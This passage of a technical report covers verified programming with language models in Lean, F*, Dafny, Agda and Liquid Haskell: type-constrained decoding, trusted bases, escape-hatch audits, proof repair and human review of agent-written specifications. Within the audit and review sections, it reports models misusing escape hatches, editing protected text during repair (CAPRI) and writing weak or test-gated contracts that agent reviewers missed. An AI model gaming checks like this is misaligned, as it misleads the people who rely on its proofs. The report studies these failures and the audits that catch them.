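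Some of this difference comes from the tools. F* also sends separate lemmas to the SMT solver, and the resulting errors can be just as unhelpful. Agda, however, shows the type of a missing piece inside an intrinsic program. One of the F* experts in the study by Jain and colleagues complained of the "opacity" of the errors, and a model without a good explanation of a failure probably has the same difficulty.

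### Enforcing types token by token

Types can also guide a model before it has finished an expression. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. In type-constrained decoding, a checker tests after each proposed token whether the program so far can still be completed into a well-typed one. If it can't, the checker discards the token and tests the model's next choice.

In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) built such a checker for part of TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript. In one example, the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` requires text. The checker searches the operations available on numbers, finds that `.toString()` produces text, and allows that continuation. It rejects a comma, because the first argument would then have the wrong type.

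The method reduced compilation errors by 75% on HumanEval and 56% on MBPP, two sets of short programming problems, across six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by an average of only 3.5% in relative terms. For Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval, that share rose from 79.6% to 81.8%. Generation took roughly 40 to 50% longer.

Mündler and colleagues applied the constraint only to programs that had failed to compile without it. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, applied it to every program and got the opposite result. Unconstrained models passed more tests in all 24 settings, although two of the differences weren't statistically significant. At the lowest level of randomness, Qwen2.5 32B scored 82.3% on HumanEval without the constraint and 72.3% with it.

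They blame the checker's incompleteness, meaning it rejects some valid programs, such as those that refer to a function defined later in the file. The model then has to continue with code it would rarely write and often runs out of time or tokens. *ChopChop* (2025) proves that a complete checker, which never rejects a program that could still be finished correctly, can't reduce the chance of reaching a valid solution.

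A complete checker is impossible for the types in this report. In the TypeScript subset, every basic type has an obvious value, such as `0` or an empty string, so a function can always be finished with a suitable return value. There is no such guarantee for a type like `m:list int { sorted m /\ ... }`, and some refinement types have no values at all. To determine whether a partial program can be completed, the checker would have to determine whether a suitable program and proof exist, which no algorithm can do for every specification.

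A checker could give up after a short search, but it would then reject valid programs. It could instead reject only what is certainly wrong, but the model could then run into dead ends. A more modest checker would enforce the ordinary part of each type and rule out undefined names, the most common error in GPT-5's Idris programs. Even this requires access to the model's token probabilities, which commercial services usually don't provide in full.

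*TyFLow* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write typing proofs instead of text. To produce a function call, the model chooses the typing rule for calls, which creates two smaller goals, a function and an argument of the matching type. The finished proof contains the program, so the model generates both together. Huang and colleagues report that generating the program and its typing proof one after the other works less well, because the model has to learn how the two correspond. The method covers only ordinary types, whose proofs need no invariants or lemmas.

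### How experts combine the two

When a proof was difficult, the F* and Verus experts sometimes changed the specification, either to correct it or to make the proof easier. One F* expert gave the specification the same structure as the program to simplify the proof. A model doing vericoding can choose the specifications of its helper functions, but the main specification is fixed.

Jain and colleagues also grouped the sessions by working habits. In F*, the "specification-first planners" devoted 74% of their early edits to specification and proof, compared with 46% for the "rapid verifiers", who ran the checker most often. Both planner sessions succeeded, as did two of the three rapid-verifier sessions. With so few sessions, the difference may mean nothing.

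The researchers then built an F* agent that imitates the planners. OpenAI's o3 writes a sketch with the specifications, helper functions and likely lemmas. A second agent turns the sketch into F* code and corrects it using the errors the checker reports. The agent solved binary search with seven calls to the checker, and computed the difference between a list's largest and smallest elements with eight. A baseline without the planning stage solved neither task within 30 calls. This comparison doesn't show that planning made the difference, because it covered only two tasks and the baseline also used a different model, o4-mini, and had no instructions for using tools.

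### Does joint development favour the intrinsic style?

One clear advantage of the intrinsic style is that it makes the proof hard to ignore. A model can't get `max_from` accepted without stating what is true of the accumulator, whereas it can finish `listMaxB` and run into the problem later. But a precise type doesn't make the model plan. It can still write the first program it comes up with and then try to get it to verify by adding lemma calls, or postpone the proof with `admit`.

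P³ and IDS used separate theorems but still got the main benefit, which is choosing a program with its proof in mind. Their results are good evidence against writing an extrinsic program before considering its proof, but not against the intrinsic style, which neither system tried.

Separate proofs also make it easier to judge a program on qualities such as speed before its proof is complete. IDS measured the speed of unfinished candidates and used the results to guide its next design. Where a comparison was possible, its programs were on average 1.42 times as fast as those it produced without these measurements. An intrinsic program with `admit` in place of the missing proofs could be tested in the same way, though less conveniently.

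Even if a model plans the program and proof together, the intrinsic style saves it from writing the recursion twice. The F* experiment outlined in the previous section could measure how much this helps by giving the model the same joint plan for both versions. Any remaining difference would have to come from writing and checking the code, since the plan would already supply the algorithm, invariants and lemmas.

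## What does the checker guarantee, and at what cost?

However a model produces a program and its proof, the checker's acceptance means that the program meets its specification, provided that everything in the trusted base is correct. The specification itself may still not describe the intended behavior. *MutDafny* (2025) cites an earlier study that found 16 faults in three formally verified distributed systems, some of them due to wrong or incomplete specifications.

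### One obligation, two checkers

Rothgang, Peyrot and colleagues (2026), in *Lava*, give a small Liquid Haskell example:

```
let x :: {x:Int | 5 < x} = 8 in div 42 x
```

The type of `div` requires a divisor greater than 0, and the type of `x` guarantees an integer greater than 5. The checker must therefore prove that every integer greater than 5 is also greater than 0. A fact that the checker must prove before it can accept a program is called a proof obligation.

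Liquid Haskell translates the obligation into a formula and passes it to an SMT solver. The solver tries to satisfy the opposite claim, that some `x` has `5 < x` but not `0 < x`. It returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable), and Liquid Haskell accepts the program without receiving a proof.

In Lean, the same obligation needs an explicit proof:

```
theorem positive (x : Int) (h : 5 < x) : 0 < x :=
  Int.lt_trans (by decide) h
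```

The library theorem `Int.lt_trans` states that `a < b` and `b < c` together imply `a < c`. The tactic `decide` produces a proof of `0 < 5`, and `h` is the given proof of `5 < x`. The kernel checks that these two proofs fit the theorem and that the conclusion is `0 < x`. This check does not depend on who or what wrote the proof. If a bug in `decide` produced a faulty proof, the kernel would reject it, so neither the tactic nor a model that calls it is part of the trusted base.

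Most obligations are much larger. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a Verus loop that computes an upper bound for a list of integers. The loop invariant is that the bound is at least as large as every element processed so far. To show that one pass through the loop preserves the invariant, the solver assumes that some element exceeds the new bound and derives a contradiction. If the element came earlier, the assumption contradicts the old invariant, and if it is the current element, the assumption contradicts the way the loop updates the bound. The argument is short, but the query that Verus generates for it has about 6,000 lines, mostly axioms about vectors and other standard types. A mistake in those axioms could lead even a perfect solver to accept a false claim.

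### What each language trusts

| Language | What must be correct for an accepted proof to be valid |
|---|---|
| Lean, Rocq | The kernel, its logic, and any axioms the proof uses |
| Agda | The type checker, which has no small separate kernel, and any axioms |
| F* | The type checker, the translation into the solver's logic, and Z3 |
| Dafny | The translation into Boogie (an intermediate language for verification), Boogie itself, and the solver |
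| Liquid Haskell | The Haskell compiler GHC, the refinement checker, and the solver |

The solvers are very large. Shah and colleagues count 519,367 lines of code in Z3 and 358,294 in its main rival, cvc5, and note that researchers have found bugs in existing solvers. Their own solver, Sundance, has 13,612 lines and uses an existing program for the purely logical part of the search. It produces a proof for every "unsat" answer, which a separate program can check. If a verifier used Sundance and checked these proofs, its results would no longer depend on the solver being correct, though they would still depend on the translation being correct.

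This extra assurance comes with a lower solve rate. On Verus queries that Shah and colleagues hadn't used during development, Sundance solved 90.2% within a minute. Z3 solved 97.7% when it also had to produce proofs, but only 82.7% within ten seconds. Without proofs, Z3 solves nearly all of them, as expected, because the queries come from projects that people had already verified with Z3. Sundance solved only 56.7% of F* queries.

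None of this depends on whether the verification is intrinsic or extrinsic. *Axioms*, a chapter of Lean's manual, has an intrinsic function, `nextOdd`, whose type guarantees that the result is odd and equals either the input or the input plus one. Its definition has the program in the field `val` and the proof in the field `property`, and the kernel checks that proof exactly as it would check a separate theorem. Similarly, F* relies on Z3 for both the intrinsic `append` and the extrinsic lemma `app_length`. Someone who wants a small trusted base should therefore choose a language with a kernel, and can then use either style.

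### Lava: a second check for Liquid Haskell

A project that already uses a solver-based language can instead have a kernel repeat the check. After Liquid Haskell accepts a program, for example, Lava translates it into Rocq, whose kernel checks it again.

The main difficulty is that Liquid Haskell functions can appear in both programs and specifications. For example, the type of `get xs i`, a list lookup like the F* one, requires `i` to be within range. Every call in a program has to meet that requirement, but in specifications the solver treats `get` as a mathematical function with a value for every input.

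Lava therefore generates two Rocq definitions. The first is a function that takes its inputs along with proofs that those inputs meet the requirements. The second is a relation that connects a list and a position to the element the Haskell code would return. Lava also generates proofs that the relation never gives two different results for the same input, and that it agrees with the function on all permitted inputs.

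In the division example, Liquid Haskell silently treats a number greater than 5 as a number greater than 0. In Rocq, a value of a refined type is a pair of a number and a proof, so Lava has to take the number out and pair it with a new proof. About 6,000 lines of tactics search for these proofs in place of the SMT solver. The tactics don't add to the trusted base, because the kernel checks every proof they find. If they fail, the user can write the proof by hand.

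Using Lava still requires some trust in its translation, which is implemented in about 4,000 lines of Haskell and starts from GHC's internal version of the program. Rothgang and colleagues prove that the translation preserves what programs compute and what their types mean. They also prove that if Liquid Haskell accepted a proof of a contradiction, Rocq would reject the translated version. The proofs cover a simplified core language, not the Haskell code that implements Lava.

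Lava doesn't support polymorphic functions, which work for values of any type, so even a function that joins two lists has to be written for a specific element type. Recursive calls must be on a direct part of the input, which rules out quicksort because it calls itself on the two lists that `partition` returns. Lava also excludes some uses of functions as values.

Rothgang and colleagues tested Lava on eight programs, five of them designed to exercise particular features. The tactics proved every obligation without help. The 1,003 lines of Liquid Haskell became 14,677 lines of Rocq, which took 45 minutes and 35 seconds to check. One 67-line program accounted for more than half of that time, while the longest, with 437 lines, took about four minutes. The tactics proved most obligations immediately, but a few took minutes each.

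Liquid Haskell itself took only seconds, but Lava is far too slow to give a model feedback after every edit. It makes more sense to let the model work with the solver and then run Lava once on the finished program.

### What the computer actually runs

Even a kernel checks only source code. After erasure, a compiler translates the remaining code into another language. F* can produce OCaml, for example, and Dafny can produce C#, Go, JavaScript, Java, Python or C++. For the running program to be correct, both this compiler and the target language's compiler or interpreter must be correct.

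The checker may also use a simplified model of how the program runs. Haskell's `Int` has a largest value, but Lava translates it into Rocq's unbounded integers, and Liquid Haskell leaves overflow undefined. So neither check would catch a program that fails because a number gets too large.

Another gap is code written in other languages. Dafny programs can call functions written in, say, C#, and Dafny assumes that these functions meet their stated contracts. It can insert run-time tests of the contracts, which provide some evidence but no proof.

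An executable isn't evidence of a finished proof. Dafny can compile a program with verification turned off. Lean generates no code for proofs, so it will compile `nextOdd` even if the proof in `property` rests on a false axiom.

Mixing proofs into a program means the compiler has slightly more to erase. The F* compiler has to delete the lemma calls in `sort_intrinsic` without deleting anything else, while the plain `sort` has no such calls. But the same compiler translates both, and most of its possible bugs are unrelated to proofs. Liquid Haskell largely avoids the issue for intrinsic specifications, because they are comments that GHC ignores. The added risk therefore comes from proof steps inside the code, not from a precise type, and is probably small.

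### Escape hatches and audits

All these languages have escape hatches that let a programmer skip a proof. Some introduce a fact without proof, such as an axiom in Lean, a postulate in Agda or a lemma without a body in Dafny. Others turn off a check, such as the check that recursion ends. Escape hatches have legitimate uses, but a model that is asked only to make the checker accept its code can misuse them. Code in each language therefore needs an audit for escape hatches as well as a check.

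Lean editors mark a proved theorem with a blue double check mark, but according to the Lean manual, the mark appears even if the theorem uses a lemma whose proof is the placeholder `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` reveals such gaps by listing every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. Normally the list contains at most three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. If a proof is unfinished, the list includes `sorryAx`. A name containing `_native` means that the proof relied on running compiled code, so trusting the proof also requires trusting Lean's compiler.

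For an intrinsic function such as `nextOdd`, `#print axioms nextOdd` lists the axioms used by both the program and its proof. For a plain function, the same command does not cover the separate correctness theorems, so the auditor has to know their names and run the command on each.

Lean's manual recommends an additional check, using a tool called `comparator`, for proofs that might be deliberately misleading, a category in which it includes unreviewed proofs by AI. A trusted person writes a file with the theorem statements, leaving the proofs as `sorry`, and the model submits a second file with the proofs filled in. The tool builds the submission in a sandbox, confirms that the statements and all the definitions they use are unchanged, and rejects any axiom that isn't on a permitted list. It can also run the proofs through several independently written kernels, so that a bug in one of them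 isn't enough to let a false proof through. The original statements still have to be right, and the sandbox has to be secure.

F*'s `--report_assumes error` option turns any use of an escape hatch such as `assume` or `admit` into an error. F*'s *Rubrics, Templates, and Audits*, a chapter on working with AI agents, recommends also checking whether the agent ran F* with the required options and whether it changed any definitions or signatures.

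Agda's safe mode, `--safe`, forbids postulates, unfinished proofs and ways of switching off the termination check. It also forbids instructions that could change a program's meaning during compilation. A safe module can import only other safe modules.

The command `dafny audit` reports assumptions, axioms, declarations that Dafny was told not to verify, and contracts on external code. It also lists loops and lemmas without bodies, and methods that may run forever. But its exit code is 0 even when it finds problems, so an automated pipeline that checks only the exit code would let them through. The pipeline has to read the report, or use an option that makes the command fail if the report differs from an earlier one.

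### Unstable solvers

A solver may prove an obligation in a second, then fail on the same obligation after someone renames a variable or reorders two definitions. This is called instability. It doesn't make a successful proof less valid, but it wastes time and could mislead a model into "repairing" a correct program. F*'s *Tactics and Metaprogramming with Meta-F\** acknowledges the problem and addresses it with tactics, which can guide the solver or complete a proof without it.

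In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) ran Z3 and cvc5 on 60,000 queries made by shuffling the statements of existing ones. They counted an original query as unstable if the running times of its shuffled versions had a standard deviation at least as large as their mean. When some versions timed out, they counted the query as unstable unless the solver almost always succeeded or almost always failed. Depending on the solver and the source of the queries, 0 to 9% of randomly chosen queries were unstable, compared with 1 to 29% of queries chosen because they were hard. In some cases, the original query took nearly 16 minutes and a reordered version took almost no time.

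These queries came from other kinds of program analysis and from a solver competition, so the percentages may not apply to Dafny or F*. *A Deeper Look at Depth* (2026) studied queries from program verifiers and traced much of the instability to one mechanism. To limit long chains of reasoning, solvers count the steps that led to each expression, and this count can depend on the order of the steps. On a set of queries already known to be unstable, correcting this removed 94% of the cases in which a proof was lost, so much of the problem may be fixable.

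Dafny has an option for testing how fragile a proof is. It proves each obligation several times, with renamed variables, reordered declarations and different random choices in the solver. If the proof times vary widely, a small edit may well break the proof later. A pipeline could require a model's proofs to pass this test before accepting them.

Dafny normally combines all the assertions in a method or lemma into one query, so when proof steps are mixed into a method, any edit to its code changes the query that contains them. A separate lemma has its own query, which should make it less sensitive to such edits, though it still depends on the functions it mentions. Dafny also has an option to prove each assertion separately, which reduces this difference.

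### Replacing a proof without touching the program

A separate proof is easy to replace as long as the program stays the same. One task in the F* chapter on agents fixes the statement of a lemma about `rev` and allows any proof that F* accepts. A faster or more stable proof can replace it later without changing the compiled program.

With `sort_intrinsic`, replacing a proof step means editing the function, so someone has to confirm that only the proof changed. One way is to compare the compiled code before and after, since erasure removes the proof steps. The problem is smaller if the intrinsic program keeps its proofs separate. `nextOdd` keeps them in their own field, and `sort_intrinsic` calls lemmas such as `partition_mem`, whose proofs anyone can rewrite without editing the function.

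## What happens to the proof when the program changes?

More often, the program changes first and someone has to check whether the old proof still works. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, measured this for Lean proofs written separately from the program. Most of the proofs broke when part of the program moved into a helper function, but many of the broken proofs needed only a one-word fix.

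### Refactoring with a frozen proof

Refactoring means rewriting code without changing what it does. Mandiga and Li's benchmark, RefactorProof, has 458 refactored versions of programs from 185 VERINA tasks. A script produced each version, and Lean proved in a separate file that it gives the same result as the original on every input. Mandiga and Li then swapped the new program in, left the specification and the correctness proof exactly as they were, and ran Lean again. For each task, they computed the proof survival rate:

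```
                  versions on which the old proof still checks
survival rate  =  --------------------------------------------
                       all refactored versions of the task
```

They averaged this over all the tasks they had a proof for. VERINA supplies proofs for 46 tasks, and three models trained to write Lean proofs produced others.

| Source of the proof | Body wrapped in a `let` | Structural changes | Semantic changes | Overall |
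|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied with VERINA | 100% | 4.3% | 44.2% | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 100% | 13.3% | 72.2% | 59.3% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 100% | 26.0% | 67.6% | 64.5% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 100% | 26.8% | 72.4% | 64.6% |

The structural changes move the whole body of a function, or its `else` branch, into a new helper function. The semantic ones turn `a + b` into `b + a`, or negate a condition and swap its two branches.

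One task is to return the last digit of a number. In outline, extracting a helper changes the program like this:

```
-- before
def lastDigit (n : Nat) : Nat := n % 10

-- after
private def lastDigitBody (n : Nat) : Nat := n % 10
def lastDigit (n : Nat) : Nat := lastDigitBody n
```

The supplied proof now fails with the message "simp made no progress". Unfolding `lastDigit n` used to produce `n % 10`, which the simplification tactic `simp` could work with. Now it produces `lastDigitBody n`, and `simp` has no instruction to look inside the helper. The proof by DeepSeek's model survives because it has a line of this form:

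```
have h : lastDigit n = n % 10 := rfl
```

`rfl` makes Lean compute both sides of the equation, unfolding the helper as it does so. Among the three models' proofs, those with an `rfl` line survived structural changes in all six tasks where they occurred, while other proofs survived in 6 of 31. But `rfl` also ties the proof to the exact expression. For example, `a + b` doesn't compute to `b + a` when both are variables. Under semantic changes, proofs with `rfl` survived in none of three tasks, while proofs that gave the function's name to `simp` survived in 17 of 19. With so few tasks, these results only hint at which tactics are robust.

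The low structural rates exaggerate how much work maintenance takes. Adding the helper's name to the line that unfolds the function is often enough to repair the proof, as in `unfold lastDigit lastDigitBody`. Mandiga and Li tried this edit on every structural failure that had a suitable line. It repaired 51 of 54 supplied proofs, the kind most likely to break, and 58 of 85 proofs by the models.

The models' results come from easy tasks, because each model proved at most 16.4% of VERINA's tasks in five attempts. On the 21 to 25 tasks where a model's proof could be compared with a supplied one, the typical program is one line long and none is recursive. The models have at most 32 billion parameters, and no refactoring changed an algorithm or a data representation. The benchmark also tests only Lean proofs that are separate from the code, so it doesn't show how intrinsically verified code would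 fare.

Whether a proof survives a refactoring also depends partly on luck. When a model had found several valid proofs of one task, at least one refactoring broke some of them but not others in 54 to 71% of cases, depending on the model. A pipeline could generate a few proofs and keep the one that survives the most test refactorings.

### Depending on the body or on the contract

The supplied proof of `lastDigit` broke because it depended on the text of the function. A proof that uses only a function's contract doesn't have this weakness. For instance, the proof of a caller of `sort_typed` relies on the result being in order and having the right members. If someone replaces quicksort with merge sort, the caller's proof still holds.

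Extrinsic code can have the same protection if later proofs cite `sort_correct` and never unfold `sort`. This rule is only a convention, so an author or a model can still break it. Dafny enforces the rule for methods by hiding their bodies.

Callers rely only on the function's contract, but the function itself still has to be verified again when its code changes. Extracting a helper can take more work here than in Lean. If a programmer moves `n % 10` into a new Dafny method without giving it a postcondition, verification of the original method fails, because Dafny assumes nothing about the helper's result. The programmer has to write a contract for code that didn't need one before. F* requires less work for a short pure helper, because its solver can use the helper's body, but a recursive helper usually needs a precise type or a lemma of its own.

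### When the invariant changes

So far the specification has stayed the same. Suppose instead that a program stores names under numeric keys, as an ordinary list of pairs, and its owner decides that no key may occur twice. In F*, the new rule can go into the type:

```
type table = t:list (nat & string) { unique_keys t }
```

Functions that only read a table still pass. Every function that returns a table now has to guarantee unique keys, so F* rejects an `add` function that simply puts a new pair at the front. Code that passes a plain list to any of these functions also fails unless F* can verify that the list's keys are unique. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a blog post about writing a decompressor in Lean, warns that very strong types can enlarge a change in this way, because the change spreads to every type derived from the changed one.

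In the extrinsic style, the table remains a plain list and the program still compiles. The owner adds a lemma for each function that should preserve uniqueness, and discovers the problem with `add` when trying to prove its lemma. If nobody states that lemma, `add` keeps creating duplicates. The intrinsic version takes more work on the day of the change partly because it reveals the places that need attention.

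Even with separate theorems, one change can break many proofs, since many of the theorems may mention the same invariant. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes a verified garbage collector, a program that reclaims unused memory. The collector's original proof didn't cover programs that modify existing objects. Such modifications can make an older object point to a younger one. Supporting these programs invalidated the collector's invariant, so the researchers used Codex to repair the proofs that depended on it.

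Indexed data types are more fragile than refinements, because writing an index in a different but equivalent way can stop the code from type-checking, as it did in Swierstra's fast reversal. In *Analysis and Synthesis of Inductive Families*, Ko (2014) changes the result type of vector append in Agda from length `m + n` to `n + m`, and both cases of the function then need an explicit conversion.

### One list becomes eight

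Ko also describes a library with plain lists, vectors, ordered lists and ordered vectors. Adding lists indexed by their keys calls for key-indexed vectors, ordered key-indexed lists and ordered key-indexed vectors as well. The library then has eight types instead of four, and each needs its own version of `insert`. In general, `k` independent properties can produce `2^k` types.

With separate predicates, there is one list type and one `insert`. One lemma shows that `insert` adds one to the length, and another shows that it preserves order. An ordered vector is a list with both proofs attached. Refinement types combine just as easily. In F*, an ordered vector is `l:list int{length l = n /\ sorted l}`. The need for a separate type for each combination of properties therefore comes from indexed data types, and it affects Agda programmers most.

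McBride (2010), in *Ornamental Algebras, Algebraic Ornaments*, proposed a way to derive the variants instead of writing each one from scratch. An ornament describes how to turn a data type into a more informative one with the same structure, by adding data to its constructors or making its index more precise. Lists, for example, are natural numbers with an element attached to each successor:

```
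Nat          List A
zero         nil
suc n        cons x xs
```

Every ornament comes with a function that strips off the additions. Stripping the elements from a list leaves a number, which is the list's length. McBride then shows how to turn a recursive function such as `length` into an index, which produces the vector type automatically.

Dagand and McBride (2012), in *Transporting Functions across Ornaments*, extended the idea to functions. Comparing two numbers and looking up a list element turn out to be nearly the same program:

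```
m     < zero   = false      lookup m       nil         = nothing
zero  < suc n  = true       lookup zero    (cons x xs) = just x
suc m < suc n  = m < n      lookup (suc m) (cons x xs) = lookup m xs
```

One ornament turns numbers into lists, and another turns truth values into optional elements. With both, the programmer can write `lookup` by reusing the recursion of `<` and supplying only the element to return. The construction also yields a proof that `lookup m xs` finds an element exactly when `m < length xs`. In the same way, addition of numbers guides the definition of list append.

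Ko's solution relies on the extrinsic style. To insert into a vector, his library converts it into a list and a proof of its length, applies the ordinary `insert` and the length lemma, and converts the result back. Callers see only vectors, and a new property requires one more lemma about `insert` instead of another set of handwritten types and functions. This is much like the bundled list that Rocq's library recommends.

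### Repairing proofs when a data type changes

Ornaments help create a new type next to an old one. If the new type replaces the old one, the existing proofs also need updating. *Proof Repair across Type Equivalences* (Ringer, Porter and colleagues, 2020) presents Pumpkin Pi, a Coq plugin for updating them.

Their simplest example swaps the two constructors of the list type, so that `cons` comes before `nil`. This breaks the standard library's proof that `rev (x ++ y) = rev y ++ rev x`, where `++` joins two lists. The proof script handles the empty list first, but Coq now presents the other case first. Rearranging the script is harder than it looks, since its six lines have 720 possible orders and some of their arguments have to change too. One command repairs it:

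```
Repair Old.list New.list in rev_app_distr.
```

Pumpkin Pi works on the proof term, the full proof that Coq builds from the script, rather than on the script itself. It replaces each old constructor and induction principle in the term with its new counterpart, then suggests a new script for people to maintain. The new proof no longer refers to the old type, so the programmer can delete that type.

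The method works whenever the two types are equivalent, meaning that functions can convert values in both directions without losing anything. For example, vectors of length `n` are equivalent to lists that come with a proof that their length is `n`, but not to plain lists. The programmer proves the facts about length, and Pumpkin Pi ports the rest. With its help, Ringer and colleagues wrote some proofs about vectors in hours after struggling with them by hand for days. But moving from unary to binary numbers with the tool took about as long as it had taken experts by hand, and the tool saved no time when they added a constructor to a small programming language.

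In *Proof Repair and (Co)algebra Equivalences*, Plante, Paul and colleagues (2026) worked out the theory behind such tools. They show that repair doesn't need univalence, a principle that treats equivalent types as equal, so a similar tool should be possible in Lean, whose logic rules univalence out. They also note that current tools can't repair a change between types whose indices are of different kinds. Intrinsic programmers can expect to make such changes, for example by replacing an index that records a list's length with one that records its keys.

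### Do agents make the difference unimportant?

A language model can try to repair a proof without first having an equivalence. Xu and Odersky (2026), in *Agentic Proof Automation*, used agents on a 14,000-line Lean development about a small programming language. When they added mutable references to the language, proofs broke throughout the code. An agent worked through one file in 14 minutes, fixing ten separate problems with 27 edits and 18 compiler runs.

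The agent couldn't fix a theorem about hiding the capabilities, or permissions, that a program doesn't use, because the new rules had made the theorem false. They let a program read a memory cell without the matching capability. The agent reported the missing condition, and the researchers confirmed this and told it to add the condition to the rules. A tool that only translated old proofs into new ones could not have suggested the condition.

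Repair by a model also carries the risk that it will change more than the proof. In *CAPRI*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) had models repair twelve broken proofs in Isabelle, another proof assistant. Isabelle accepted the final result in 144 of 180 runs, but in six of those the model had altered text it was supposed to leave alone. All six occurred in setups that let the model edit the whole file. When the model could edit only the body of the proof, it broke no rules and made 29 valid repairs in 36 runs, against 31 in 36 in the comparable whole-file setup.

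That restriction is easy to impose on a separate proof, but not on `sort_intrinsic`, where the program and the lemma calls share one body.

When code is refactored under a fixed specification, agents probably reduce the difference between the styles to some computing time. Spiwack (2026), in *Are we formal proofs yet?*, likewise found them effective at updating proofs after a code change. It is less certain that agents reduce the difference as much when an invariant changes. F*'s chapter on agents mentions a 253-commit change that agents made, guided by dependently typed interfaces. Large changes to intrinsic code are therefore feasible, but there is no extrinsic version of this change to compare it with.

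RefactorProof seems to have no counterpart for F*, Liquid Haskell or Agda. It would need a different design, because an intrinsic program often has no separate proof to keep fixed. If the solver finds the proof, the experimenter can only refactor the program, keep its type and see whether it still passes. If the program contains lemma calls, the refactoring has to move them too. Solver instability would add failures unrelated to style, so each program would need several runs. The more useful test would change the specification, for example by adding `unique_keys` to the same F* program written in intrinsic and extrinsic styles, and record how many signatures and lemmas the agent had to edit and how much work the repair took.

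## What must a human reviewer read?

After an agent changes a program and repairs its proofs, the checker rechecks every proof, so no person has to. But a person still has to judge whether the specification describes what they wanted. According to F*'s *On Abstraction & Rubrics*, a chapter on working with agents, the promise of this kind of programming is that reading the specification should be enough. Agents have now written enough verified code to test that promise.

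### 5,000 lines out of 100,000

AutoCLRS, from March 2026, is a library of verified algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*, known as CLRS. Swamy's *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* describes how agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it in F* and Pulse. Swamy first asked, in a single line, for a selection of algorithms with proofs of correctness, and the agent soon produced about 10,000 lines. He then spent about a month, alongside other work, asking for better specifications. The library grew to more than 100,000 lines, none written by Swamy himself, covering about 50 algorithms and data structures.

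By his very rough count, a reviewer has to audit about 5,000 lines of specification, a twentieth of the text. That is still about 100 lines per algorithm, and the reviewer has to understand each algorithm to judge its specification.

### The Dijkstra contract

Dijkstra's algorithm works on a graph, which is a set of points (vertices) joined by edges, each with a weight such as a distance. It finds the shortest distance from one vertex, the source, to every other. The AutoCLRS version fills two arrays. `dist` holds the distances, and `pred` holds, for each vertex, the one before it on a shortest path. In simplified notation, the main parts of the contract are:

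```
requires
  source < n /\ length weights == n * n /\
  all_weights_non_negative weights /\ weights_in_range weights n
ensures
  (forall v. v < n ==> dist[v] == sp_dist weights n source v) /\
  shortest_path_tree pred weights n source /\
  dijkstra_complexity_bounded steps_after steps_before n
```

The third precondition is needed because the algorithm can give wrong answers if a weight is negative. The fourth is a technicality that arises because F*'s integers don't include infinity. The program instead uses a very large number to mean "no path found yet", so the weights must be small enough that no actual distance reaches it.

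The postcondition depends on three definitions that the reader has to look up. The first, `sp_dist`, is a recursive function that computes the shortest distance. Instead of studying its body, a reviewer can rely on two lemmas that the agent proved. `sp_dist_optimal` establishes that no path is shorter than the distance `sp_dist` returns. A function that always returned 0 would also satisfy that lemma, so `sp_dist_achievable` constructs a path of exactly the returned length. Together, the two lemmas determine the value of `sp_dist` wherever a path exists.

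Both lemmas consider only paths with at most `n - 1` edges, and the reader has to see why that is enough. A path with more edges must visit some vertex twice. Since no weight is negative, cutting out the loop between the two visits can't increase the path's total weight. The reader must also check the definitions of `path_weight`, `path_valid` and `path_all_edges_exist`, which the lemmas use. A third lemma covers vertices that have no path from the source, and it uses another definition, `reachable`.

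The second part of the postcondition, `shortest_path_tree`, is easier. If `p` comes before `v` in the tree, the distance to `v` must equal the distance to `p` plus the weight of the edge between them.

The third part of the contract concerns running time. It requires the program's ghost counter to rise by exactly `n + 2 * n * n`. To understand this figure, a reviewer has to read the code as well as the specification, to find out what the program counts. Swamy found that it counts one step for each vertex in the initial loop, one for each vertex examined in the search for the nearest unvisited one, and one for each edge considered. Calls to the standard library aren't counted.

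The contract is intrinsic, but the lemmas that explain `sp_dist` are extrinsic. A reader who looks only at the function's signature will see that the program computes `sp_dist`, but not that `sp_dist` is the shortest distance.

Formal mathematics has the same problem. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) examined a published collection of formal proofs and counted 218 local definitions behind 38 theorem statements. One file had 60 definitions for four theorems. The statement files totaled only about 56 kilobytes, but they redefined the important notions instead of using the versions in Lean's mathematical library, so a reader couldn't assume that other people had checked those definitions.

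### How the contract got that far

The first version of the Dijkstra contract guaranteed only that the source's distance to itself was at most 0. A later version required every distance to be at most `sp_dist`, which a program could satisfy by filling the array with zeros. Another version added a loop at the end that tested the computed distances and reported the result in an extra output. The contract then guaranteed a basic property of the distances only if the test succeeded.

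Swamy had agents review the specifications in several rounds, but they missed the extra loop, which he noticed himself. The Dijkstra code and related modules went through 46 commits, and he gave feedback on their specifications about a dozen times. His group later wrote small tests for the library's specifications. RiSE MSR's *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (2026) points out that these tests also need review but can be easier to read than the specifications.

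Pulse originally proved only that a program is correct if it finishes, so a reviewer had to check by hand that every loop ends. One of Swamy's colleagues added a termination check for loops, and the agent then supplied the required annotations for nearly every loop, so reviewers no longer had to check those loops by hand for termination.

### Four contracts for sorting

AutoCLRS includes insertion sort, merge sort, heapsort and quicksort. All four do the same job, but the agents gave them four slightly different contracts. Here are the main guarantees of two of them, where `s` is the array's contents before the call and `s'` is its contents afterwards:

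```
insertion_sort:  sorted s' /\ permutation s s'

heapsort:        sorted_upto s' n /\ permutation s s' /\
                 (forall k. n <= k /\ k < length s ==> s'[k] == s[k])
```

Heapsort sorts only the first `n` elements and leaves the others where they were. If `n` is the length of the array, the two guarantees are equivalent, but the reviewer has to work that out and check the definition of `sorted_upto`. Heapsort also has a precondition about the array's size, presumably to keep its index calculations from overflowing.

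The F* chapter replaces the four contracts with one interface. Simplified, it is:

```
class array_sort = {
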